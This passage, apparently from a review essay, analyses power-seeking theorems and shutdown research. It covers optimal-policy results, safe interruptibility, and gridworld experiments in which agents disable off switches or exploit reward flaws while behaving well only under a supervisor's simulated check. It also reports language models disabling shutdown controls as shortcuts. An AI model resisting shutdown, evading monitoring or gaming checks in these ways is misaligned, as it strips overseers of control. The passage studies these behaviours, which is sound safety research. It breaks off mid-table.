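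Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say in a footnote that their use of "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. Their discussion limits the claim to cases without prior information, where they think we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking. Thorstad's reply, in effect, is that we do have prior information, because people design and train these systems. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad called the theorems "designer-neutral" because they assume so little about how people design and train the systems.

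The training-compatible goal set partly answers the objection. It excludes every rearrangement that conflicts with the agent's behaviour in training, so if the agent met old ladies in training and did not rob them, a goal that favours robbing them is not counted. However, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training has no influence on the rewards of new states. Thorstad's point applies fully to those states, because a person who has learned not to rob old ladies will probably not rob old men either.

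Suppose training carries over an acceptance of shutdown to the new situation with probability q, and otherwise leaves the goal to chance. The probability of avoiding shutdown is then at least

(1 − q) × n/(n + 1)

Going from ten rooms to a million raises the second factor from 0.91 to almost 1. The first factor can be anything from 0 to 1, and no theorem about the environment determines it. This supports Thorstad's claim that the number of bad options adds little to the risk. But the count does give us reason not to expect the agent to accept shutdown by luck when training fails to carry over.

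Thorstad expects such failures to become rarer, because capable systems meet a wider range of situations in training and the known examples of learning the wrong goal often involve very simple agents. He also argues that none of these examples involves a goal close to one that would lead an agent to disempower humanity. That may be right, but avoiding shutdown is much less drastic than disempowering humanity, and a much less extreme goal could lead an agent to do it.

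### Desires drawn at random

Philosophers have also studied what would follow if an agent's goals were random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent about whose desires we know nothing. Sia's desires assign a number to each complete way the world could turn out, without rewards or discounting, and Sia chooses the action with the highest expected number. The numbers are independent of one another, and each has a distribution symmetric about the same average.

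For any two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose that two actions each lead to a certain result, a third is a coin toss between two other results, and the values Sia places on the results follow a normal distribution. We calculate that the coin toss is best for 30% of desires and each certain result for 35%. The coin toss's value is an average of two results, so it tends to be less extreme, which makes it less often the best of the three and also less often the worst. Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less to chance. The bias is fairly weak, since Gallow proves that if Sia cares which action it takes, each of three actions is best for at least 25% of desires.

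Gallow finds two other biases. In many simple decisions, Sia is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, because its future self will then choose what it now wants. Sia also favours actions that lead to more choices. If it can take one of five prizes, offered one per day, and cares only about which prize it gets, it will pass up the first prize under four fifths of the desires it could have.

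This sounds like Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or power. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so Sia will usually play. In a version that stops after two rounds, we find that playing at least once is optimal for about 64% of desires drawn from a normal distribution.

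The example distinguishes having more choices from staying alive, but it assumes that Sia's desires about different worlds are independent, under which Sia is as likely to be pleased by dying in the first round as by any other result. If Sia wanted something achievable only by surviving, it would take the safe option every time. Gallow's random desires are open to the same objection as the rearranged rewards, because real agents tend to value similar outcomes similarly. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow accepted that this assumption was the place to object, but asked critics which distribution they would use instead.

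Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the view that a superintelligent machine would lead to catastrophe by default. An action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. Gallow recommends careful empirical work to learn which desires AI systems will have.

### Power without a complete ranking

Tarsney drops the assumption of independence. A random agent's utility function can come from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and gives probability zero to indifference between all outcomes. An option gives an agent more power if it lets the agent choose from a larger set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome.

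If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction, as some extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. But real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so these comparisons seldom apply.

Tarsney proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options and also predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares two kinds of control. With four outcomes, the agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The expected utilities are:

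| Agent's utilities | Rule one out | Favour one |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is bad (0), three are good (1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good (1), three are bad (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney calls these agents "easy to please" and "hard to please". The first kind mainly wants protection from the worst outcome, and the second wants help getting the best one. With independent uniform utilities, we find that each option is better exactly half the time. Tarsney's result shows why a complete ranking such as POWER's has to depend on a chosen distribution of rewards.

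Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. No option can be better than absolute power for an agent that cares only about outcomes. Because this is true for every utility function, the argument does not require counting goals, and Thorstad's objection to rearrangements does not affect it.

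Trying to gain such power may still leave an agent worse off, and whether it will try depends on its goals. Suppose that each of the four outcomes is equally likely if the agent does nothing. It can instead try to gain absolute power, but failure brings about its worst outcome. By our calculation, the hard-to-please agent should try if the chance of success is above 25%, while the easy-to-please agent needs a chance above 75%.

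Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict relatively little about future AI systems if they operate in a world with many competing powers. Tarsney also leaves aside agents that dislike power-seeking in itself, and does not argue that real systems will have anything like random goals. But precise figures may not matter much, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be worrying.

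### Whether safe behaviour survives small changes

A developer who has tested a system knows more about it than which orbit its goal belongs to. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that shuts down in one MDP will also do so in a similar one. It concerns small changes, whereas the earlier paper, which Krakovna also co-wrote, concerns a new situation cut off from everything in training.

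Such an agent might shut down for reasons nobody would choose. In one example from earlier research, every reward is negative except for a reward of zero when the agent is off, so it shuts down as soon as it can. Gunter and colleagues note that this agent is fairly safe but not very useful.

They compare MDPs with a bisimulation metric, which counts two states as close if they give similar rewards and the same actions lead to states that are also close. Suppose that every policy within ε of optimal in the original MDP shuts down in at most N steps on average. They prove that, if no other state closely resembles shutdown, every policy within ε/2 of optimal in any sufficiently similar MDP shuts down in at most N + 1 steps on average.

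The exception is what they call "playing dead". Their example has a hibernation state that is identical to being off, except that the agent has a tiny chance of escaping at each step. The original and altered MDPs can be as close as we like, yet every nearly optimal policy shuts down in the original and none does in the altered one.

In their construction, however, every arrow that led to Off now leads to hibernation, so no policy could reach Off. The example shows the danger of an off switch that does not quite work more than it shows an agent choosing to deceive. If the agent could choose between Off and hibernation, it would have a small reason to prefer hibernation. With γ = 0.9, a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape at each step and a value of 10 outside, we calculate that hibernation is worth about 0.1 and Off is worth zero.

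Their other theorem does not require a nearly optimal policy or any reward function. It covers a fixed policy whose behaviour changes smoothly with its input, and they use it to model a language model. A state includes the model's internal representation of a text, and an action is the next piece of text it produces. For small enough changes, the fall in the probability of ever shutting down is less than the size of the change multiplied by

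(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of shutdown states)

where λ is close to 1 if the agent takes a long time to shut down. If there is one shutdown state and the agent has a 10% chance of entering it at each step, λ is 0.9 and the multiplier is 110. A change of size 0.001 then lowers the probability by less than 11 percentage points. If the chance per step is 1%, the multiplier is 10,100, and the same change gives a limit above 100%, which is no limit at all. The size of a change is also a sum over all states and actions, of which a language model has an enormous number.

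Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for practical use, and they ran no experiments to test whether real systems are more stable than the bounds guarantee. Their definition of safety is also lenient, because an agent counts as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists at first. Almost any agent would meet this definition if it were given a tiny chance of shutting down at every step.

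The language-model result may also become harder to apply as models improve. It requires the model to represent inputs in real use much as it represents inputs in testing. A more capable model will be better at telling a test from real use, so its representations of the two will differ more. However, developers can measure that difference directly.

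## Learning algorithms trained in small environments

The power-seeking theorems leave out the algorithm that produces an agent's policy. Other theorems predict what a particular algorithm, such as Q-learning, will learn if it runs for long enough. Researchers have tested several of these predictions by training agents in small environments. Most of the tested predictions concern whether an agent learns to avoid interruption or shutdown.

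### Why interruptions change what some agents learn

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns more reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person must shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot may learn from these interruptions to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

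Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in the environment. The operator replaces the agent's action with another, and the agent receives the same data as if it had chosen that action itself. An operator can interrupt any agent this way, but the interruptions may change what the agent learns, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes for groups of agents. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again.

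Q-learning has this property and Sarsa, another standard algorithm, does not. The two differ only in the target towards which they move their estimate for the last action:

Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for taking action a′ in s′. Q-learning always uses the highest estimate, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next, even if the operator imposed it.

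We can adapt the numbers in Orseau and Armstrong's proof to the warehouse. Let γ be 0.5. Sorting boxes gives 0.9 and keeps the robot inside, while going outside gives 1. Once outside, the robot can carry a box for a reward of 1 or stand still for 0, and either way it is back inside at the next step. An operator makes it stand still half the time. The estimates settle at these values:

| | Go outside | Sort boxes | What the robot learns |
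|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.0 | 1.9 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | 1.7 | 1.8 | Stay inside |

Q-learning sets the value of being outside to the value of carrying a box, the best action there. The interruptions only add data about standing still. Sarsa instead uses the average value of carrying and standing still, so the interruptions lower its estimate for going out.

While the operator is still interrupting, the robot trained with Sarsa earns more than the one trained with Q-learning, which gets only about 1.67 by going outside, compared with 1.8 for sorting boxes. A safely interruptible agent gives up reward it could have earned by avoiding the operator.

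Orseau and Armstrong also prove that a small change fixes Sarsa. In the modified version, the target uses the action the agent's own policy would have picked instead of the one the operator imposed.

The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state again and again, which constant interruption would prevent. The operator's button must therefore sometimes fail, though less and less often, which is a drawback if the button is meant for emergencies. Under one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the chance of failure after n visits to a state can be 1/√n, which is still one in ten after a hundred visits.

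Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an ideal, uncomputable agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. They present this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. It shows that a highly capable agent need not resist shutdown, but it does not establish which algorithms people will use. Orseau and Armstrong trained no agents, and they did not know whether the result could cover policy-gradient and other policy-search methods.

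### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test environment for this problem. The agent must walk through a narrow corridor to reach a goal. One corridor cell interrupts the agent with probability 1/2, holding it there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but pressing it requires a longer walk. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, each step gives -1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

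For example, if the direct route takes ten steps, an agent that ignores the button gets 40 half the time and −100 otherwise, an average of −30. If pressing the button adds four steps, an agent that presses it always gets 36. However, the designers score the agent with a hidden performance function that counts only episodes without an interruption, and on that function ignoring the button scores 40 and pressing it scores 36.

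Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent with small neural networks. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, is off-policy, meaning it can learn about the best policy while following a different one. A2C is on-policy and learns from the policy it follows, as Sarsa does. The A2C agents learned to disable the interruption and the Rainbow agents did not, as the theory of interruption suggests.

The match depended on a change Leike and colleagues made to Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action carried out during an interruption, not the one the agent attempted. If the agent tried to move left but the environment made it move up, Rainbow learned from the move up. Had it recorded the attempted move instead, it would have learned that moving left sometimes leaves the agent stuck. This would have made the interruption part of the environment and avoiding it part of the task.

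Neither result strictly follows from the theorems, which assume a table with a separate estimate for every state and action. The runs are evidence that the two kinds of algorithm still differ when a neural network replaces the table, but weaker evidence of how reliably they differ. Leike and colleagues trained 20 agents of each kind and discarded the worst-performing quarter because A2C was unstable. If they ranked the runs by reward, A2C agents that never discovered the button would have been among the most likely to be discarded.

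### A model of modified actions

Interruption is only one way in which an agent's action can differ from the one its policy selects. A robot may have a damaged motor, or a safety filter may block certain moves. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover all such cases with a modified-action MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with one addition, a function

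P(a | π, s)

that gives the probability that the agent really takes action a in state s when its policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, not only on what the policy selects in s. It can therefore represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's behaviour elsewhere before letting it act.

In an ordinary MDP, several ways of defining the learning problem lead to the same optimal policies. With modified actions they come apart:

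| Algorithm | What it aims for | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best policy if nothing modified the actions | Proved, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state |
| Virtual Sarsa, which uses the next action its own policy selects | The same | Proved, if the agent also stops acting at random in the long run |
| Empirical Sarsa, which uses the next action that really occurs | A policy that allows for later modifications but not for any to the present action | Proved, if such a policy exists, which it may not |
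| Evolution strategies, which search for policies with a higher total reward | The best policy given the modifications | Not proved, and the search can get stuck |

Leike and colleagues attributed their results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but ignores modifications as Q-learning does. Whether an algorithm ignores modifications depends on which next action it uses in its update target.

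Langlois and Everitt use causal influence diagrams to separate two ways an agent can get around a modification. It can steer towards states where modifications constrain it less, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its policy so that the modification never occurs, for example by behaving well when someone tests it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa give an agent no incentive to do either, Empirical Sarsa gives it an incentive to do only the first, and direct reward maximisation gives it an incentive to do both.

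### Caught in simulation

The main test environment is small enough to solve by hand. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation (Sim) and doing it in reality (Real), and one time in ten it ends up in the other one. There it can complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in Sim and 2 in Real, and exploiting the flaw gives 1 in Sim and 3 in Real. When the agent enters Real, a supervisor first runs its policy in Sim. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3.

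Langlois and Everitt trained 100 agents with each algorithm, and all 100 learned the same behaviour. We have added the average reward that each policy earns, along with the behaviour that the supervisor wants:

| | First choice | In Sim | In Real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
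| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| What the supervisor wants | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

All four algorithms behaved as the theory predicts. The Q-learning agents started with the behaviour the supervisor wants because of how the program broke ties, then learned to do worse. They kept choosing Real because their estimate for it was 2.8, which is what they would get if nobody intervened. The evolution strategy found the highest-reward policy, behaving well only in the simulation, but needed orders of magnitude more data.

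None of the four algorithms produced the behaviour the supervisor wants. Langlois and Everitt think Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of them because these agents make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. An agent that openly tries to exploit a flaw is easier to correct than one that has learned to hide it.

Exploration affects learning here, although the final policies do not show it. Once the agent exploits the flaw in Sim, the supervisor blocks nearly every real attempt, so the agent can learn almost nothing more about Real. During training, these agents acted at random one time in ten, including in the supervisor's simulation, and we calculate that this got them past the check about one time in fifteen. Without these random actions, the condition for the convergence proof would fail. Langlois and Everitt point out that no general rule guarantees enough exploration when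 something else can change the agent's actions.

### Off switches and whisky

They then used two of the gridworlds from Leike and colleagues, the off-switch environment and another with a flask of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking the whisky gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
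| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every algorithm gets one environment right and the other wrong. An agent that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone, but it also ignores the effects of the whisky. The designer can avoid the conflict by deciding case by case what counts as a modified action. If the agent learns from the move it attempted while drunk instead of the move it made, drunkenness becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning will avoid the whisky. The same detail determined the Rainbow result, but here the designer chooses it deliberately. This approach requires the designer to know in advance which changes the agent should take into account.

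The convergence theorem requires updates to shrink over time. In the off-switch gridworld, agents trained with shrinking updates took far too long to learn how bad a permanent interruption is, so Langlois and Everitt used updates of a fixed size. The theorem then no longer applied, and individual Virtual Sarsa agents wavered between pressing the button and leaving it alone. Their average chance of pressing it rose late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to this instability. The "No" for Virtual Sarsa is therefore less well supported than the "No" for Q-learning.

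They also kept the rate of random actions constant, although the theorem for Virtual Sarsa requires it to fall to zero, and they report that this made no difference to the policies. For the whisky experiment, they shrank the grid to make learning easier. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so they biased the drunken moves away from the goal. The whisky result shows what each algorithm does when the experimenters make drinking harmful enough.

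A last experiment included REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they lead to high reward. The agent chooses among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, but the environment favours whichever actions the policy makes least likely. An agent choosing uniformly at random would average 0. The evolution strategy learned to select mostly the worst action and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always selected the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the two best actions and had the lowest average, −0.54. Langlois and Everitt could not yet explain precisely what REINFORCE converges to in such cases, which matters because the next design depends on policy-gradient methods.

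### Choosing a lifespan at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) change the reward instead of the update rule. They want an agent that has no preference about when it shuts down but has ordinary preferences among courses of action that last equally long. They count an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

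In the main gridworld, the agent has four moves before shutdown, and stepping on a button gives it four more. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. An agent that maximises coin value will always press the button. The intended agent would press it half the time, then collect the most valuable coin it can reach in the time it has.

To train this, they let the agent play the same gridworld many times in a row and pay less for a lifespan that it has already chosen often. The reward for a coin worth c is

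λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current round, N is how often the agent has already chosen this lifespan, k is the number of available lifespans, and m is the most it could collect in this one. λ is a constant below 1, which they set to 0.9. The agent cannot remember earlier rounds, so it has no way to alternate and can vary its lifespan only by choosing at random.

With two lifespans and 64 rounds, an agent that always presses the button and takes the best coin earns about 19 in total, by our calculation. An agent that instead chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to press the button, and then takes the best coin, earns about 67. Thornley and colleagues prove that, with two or more rounds, every policy that maximises this reward chooses between lifespans as randomly as possible and collects as much as possible within each.

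They measure these two properties separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of lifespan, −Σ p log₂ p, which with two lifespans is 1 for an even split and 0 for a fixed choice. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the lifespan it chose. They trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary reward for coins:

| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
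|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| New reward | 0.995 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 means pressing the button about 97% of the time, while 0.995 means a split no more uneven than about 54 to 46. The trained agents therefore come close to the theorem's prediction. They also learned about as quickly as the ordinary agents, and Thornley and colleagues conclude that making an agent shutdownable sacrifices little in this setting.

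That loss of usefulness looks small partly because usefulness is measured relative to the lifespan the agent chooses. Without discounting, an agent that always presses the button can collect 3 coins per round, while one that presses it half the time averages 2.5. The difference might matter to a user who wants as many coins as possible, but Thornley and colleagues chose the relative measure because rewarding total coins would reward a preference for living longer.

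The theorem also requires m, which nobody will know exactly for a complicated task. When m was left out and the value of one coin was varied, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as that coin was worth between one tenth and ten times as much as the other. The range is encouraging, although an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 can still choose one lifespan 89% of the time.

Thornley and colleagues used a tabular version of REINFORCE because standard value-based methods such as Q-learning cannot learn to choose at random. Their guarantee therefore applies to a different family of algorithms than the guarantee of safe interruptibility.

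### From coin flips to real shutdown

Thornley and colleagues respond to the concern that an agent that delays its shutdown half the time sounds unsafe. Outside a gridworld, they reply, an agent is never certain how long it will last, and it chooses among actions that change the probabilities of early and late shutdown. They argue that a neutral agent will not give anything up to change those probabilities, just as someone content to let a wheel pick an ice cream flavour has no reason to bribe the scooper to bias the wheel.

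Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves a stronger version under further conditions. The agent then compares options by adding up their expected utility given each lifespan, leaving out the probabilities of the lifespans. An example of our own shows the effect:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 99% | 1% |
| Utility if shutdown comes early | 2 | 1.9 |
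| Utility if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary expected utility | 2.01 | 2.89 |
| Sum without the probabilities | 5 | 4.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because resisting makes the better outcome much more likely. The neutral agent allows shutdown because resisting lowers its reward by 0.1 whichever outcome occurs.

The result depends on resistance having a drawback and no benefit that makes up for it. Suppose resisting involves seizing a computer that raises the utility of late shutdown to 4. The sum for resisting is then 5.9, and the neutral agent resists too. Thornley and colleagues rule this out by assuming that there is always some way to allow shutdown that is at least as good as resisting for every lifespan, such as getting the computer without resisting. That will often be true, but it depends on the situation, and training cannot guarantee it. *Revisiting the shutdown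 problem* (2026) gives neutrality the more modest aim of removing one source of resistance, the wish to live longer for future gain.

None of this reasoning applied in the gridworld, where the button always worked and the agent faced no uncertainty about its lifespan. Thornley and colleagues call the argument somewhat speculative and propose testing it with buttons that delay shutdown only some of the time. That seems the right next experiment, and it would need little more than a change to one cell.

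### Gridworlds the agent has not seen

A tabular agent cannot apply what it learned in one gridworld to another. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) therefore trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds with A2C and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and tested them on 200 others. The test set includes rotated and reflected copies, so by our count the 200 gridworlds come from 25 designs, none of which appeared in training.

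| | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| What the theorem says is optimal, with two lifespans | 1 | 1 |
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Neutrality is much further from 1 here than in the single gridworld. An average of 0.75 could mean that the agent splits its choices about 79 to 21 in every gridworld. It could also mean that the agent splits them evenly in three quarters of the gridworlds and always makes the same choice in the rest. The second case would be worse, because the agent would have a firm preference about its lifespan in a quarter of new situations.

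Even so, these agents were more useful than agents trained with the ordinary reward, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C in the first version of the paper. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random protects an agent from overfitting, or learning behavior too specific to the training gridworlds. The optimality theorem does not predict this advantage, because a policy that is optimal in every gridworld cannot be overfitted to some of them.

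The researchers also fine-tuned language models on written versions of the task, with the choices listed as options (a) to (e). The first version of the paper reported near-perfect scores. In October 2026, an update to the online summary of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, disclosed that the order of the options had caused some of these results. The researchers reran the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering, and again found that the models were useful and neutral in new contexts. As the first results illustrate, a model can earn the right score in training by learning something about the test, such as which letters to pick. The theorem does not prevent this because the reward is the same either way.

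### Testing the power-seeking fractions

These experiments test predictions about particular algorithms and rewards, while the power-seeking theorems predict how behaviour is distributed across many reward functions. To test that with trained agents, an experimenter would draw reward functions at random, train a new agent on each, and count how many avoid shutdown.

An environment with thirteen states would be enough to measure how often trained agents avoid shutdown. From Start, the agent can enter Off or a hall. From the hall, it can stay or move to any of ten rooms and stay there. Off gives its reward at every step, as in the model of Turner and colleagues. With γ = 0.9 and independent uniform rewards, avoiding Off is optimal for 87.5% of reward functions. A laptop could do a thousand short Q-learning runs, which would measure the share of trained agents that avoid Off to within about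 two percentage points.

The hall helps distinguish learned behavior from random choice. If the rooms opened directly off Start, an agent choosing at random would avoid Off 91% of the time, exactly as often as an optimal one, so agreement with the theorem would not be evidence of learning. With the hall in between, a random first move avoids Off only half the time.

We can also predict how limited exploration would change the result. Suppose the agent has learned the true value of Off, the hall and some of the rooms, and never visits the rest:

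| Rooms the agent has found | Share of agents that avoid Off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 87.5% |

The tendency to avoid shutdown would then grow during training, as the agent learns what reward it would lose by shutting down. Experimenters could check this by stopping the runs at different points. They should also compare each agent with the optimal policy for its own reward function, since errors in both directions could cancel out and make the overall share of agents that avoid shutdown look correct.

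Testing Krakovna and Kramar's argument would require a neural network, because the argument concerns states that the agent never saw in training, and a table of values keeps its initial estimates for those states. One could train a few hundred networks from different random starting weights in a level without an off switch, then move them to a new level with Off behind one door and n rooms behind another. If every goal compatible with training were equally likely, at least 50% of patient agents should avoid Off when there is one room, and at least 91% when there are ten. If the share stayed the same as rooms were added, that would suggest that the networks carry over habits from training, as the CoinRun agent did, and that counting goals does not predict their behavior.

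## How the small examples are cited as evidence about AI

Until someone runs such tests, the power-seeking theorems are still results about optimal policies and the grid runs are still calculations. Later papers often cite both to support wider claims about AI systems.

Turner and colleagues write in their conclusion, "Our results do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power." They also label their main claim about resources a conjecture. They expect that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will "tend to seek power by accumulating resources" and that this will be "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but none of their theorems is about other agents.

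"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" makes a bolder claim just before its conjecture, that agents that maximise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The paper proves that most goals lead such an agent to avoid a terminal state in a graph. The graph has no people in it, so "stop us" is an interpretation of that result. This wording could encourage other authors to cite the paper for more than it proves.

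### What the citations keep and what they drop

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal has a reason to make human overrides less likely. Clark calls power-seeking "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible" and lists these settings as optimal policies, goals compatible with training, and gridworlds. Clark also notes that the theorems concern most, but not all, reward functions, that Krakovna and Kramar's result is analytic, and that nobody knows whether leading AI systems represent shutdown as a cost.

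With those limits, "proven" is fair, although Clark mistakenly refers to symmetric reward distributions when the theorems require symmetry in the environment. "Measured" is harder to defend, because Harris and Suo's POWERplay software measures how valuable each position is, not how often agents move towards the valuable ones. Clark's introduction also omits the limits, describing power-seeking and several related problems as "measurable, predictable, and in some cases emergent properties of current systems".

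*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) repeats part of Turner and colleagues' abstract almost word for word: "Certain environmental symmetries are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power". It omits the preceding phrase, which limits the result to MDPs. The sentence is its own paragraph, under a heading about why capable systems develop self-preservation goals. It follows a claim that an agent calculating digits of π would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats, and it precedes a list of behaviours that includes hacking, deception and manipulation. The borrowed sentence is true, but most readers would probably take it as proof of the claims around it. The paper later mentions a review that found no clear example of full intentional power-seeking in current systems.

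A paraphrase can change the claim. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes and poorly stated theories. They summarise the concern about power-seeking, without endorsing it, as the idea that "whatever objective a model is given", gathering power and resources is the best way to satisfy it. Citing Turner and colleagues, they explain that this is because doing so maximises return "averaged over all theoretically possible reward functions".

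The phrase "whatever objective" turns a claim about at least half of each orbit into a claim about every goal. The reason given doesn't support even the weaker claim, because an action can be best on average and still be wrong for most goals. In Turner and colleagues' counterexample, going north gives a patient agent more POWER but is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Summerfield and colleagues also cite Krakovna and Kramar's paper, which contains no experiments, for the case of models that refuse to shut down.

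*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook chapter, is closer to the theorems. It describes "a statistical tendency where power-seeking behaviors tend to be optimal" for a wide range of objectives, though it omits the conditions on the environment. As a demonstration, it cites agents trained to play hide-and-seek that learned to lock movable blocks in place and build barriers, although they earned points only for hiding or finding each other.

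This striking result comes from a real training run, but it doesn't test the theorem. Each team had one goal, and controlling the blocks helped it win, so the reward explains the behaviour, as it does with Pac-Man's ordinary score. To test the tendency, someone would have to keep the blocks and walls, train agents on many unrelated rewards, and count how many still took control of the blocks.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) make more modest use of the theory in *Instrumental Choices*. They cite the formal work only to support their view that whether AI systems behave this way is a "well-defined" question, which they then try to answer by experiment. They gave ten language models seven office-like tasks, such as saving a training run that a cost-control system is about to terminate. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling the shutdown control.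 They varied whether the shortcut was forbidden, whether it was useful and whether the official procedure worked.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. Two models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. By our calculation, they took the shortcut in 17% of their runs, while the other eight did so in about 2%.

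All ten models faced the same tasks, so this difference must come from the models, and a theorem about the environment's graph does not explain it. The rise when the official route was blocked fits Omohundro's older argument better than the counting theorems, because each model had one assigned task and a reason to use the shortcut to complete it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use their label for a type of action without claiming to know its cause, and they say that some of the shortcuts may not count as instrumentally convergent in the strict sense.

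### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Thorstad objects to what people use the theorems to support, and calls the problem premise shifting. The argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe needs the strong premise that many AI agents would pursue some goals so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues' result is about shutdown, which Thorstad argues belongs to a later step in the argument. The result would give us reason to doubt that we could simply switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it gives little reason to expect an agent to try.

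He illustrates the missing premise with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open may have to take resources from people and stop them from interfering. Following Gallow, he replies that disempowering people might itself close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The second is that the theorems may already show that agents will seek power. He replies that POWER is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that position in order to save the whales.

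The gap is easy to see in a small example of our own. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, quietly evade them, or take control from them. Off is a single terminal state, and evading and taking control lead to separate sets of rooms, 20 in all, where the agent can stay for good. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the shares of goals are:

| Rooms reached by evading | Rooms reached by taking control | Avoiding shutdown is optimal | Taking control is optimal |
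|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 10 | 95% | 48% |
| 1 | 19 | 95% | 90% |

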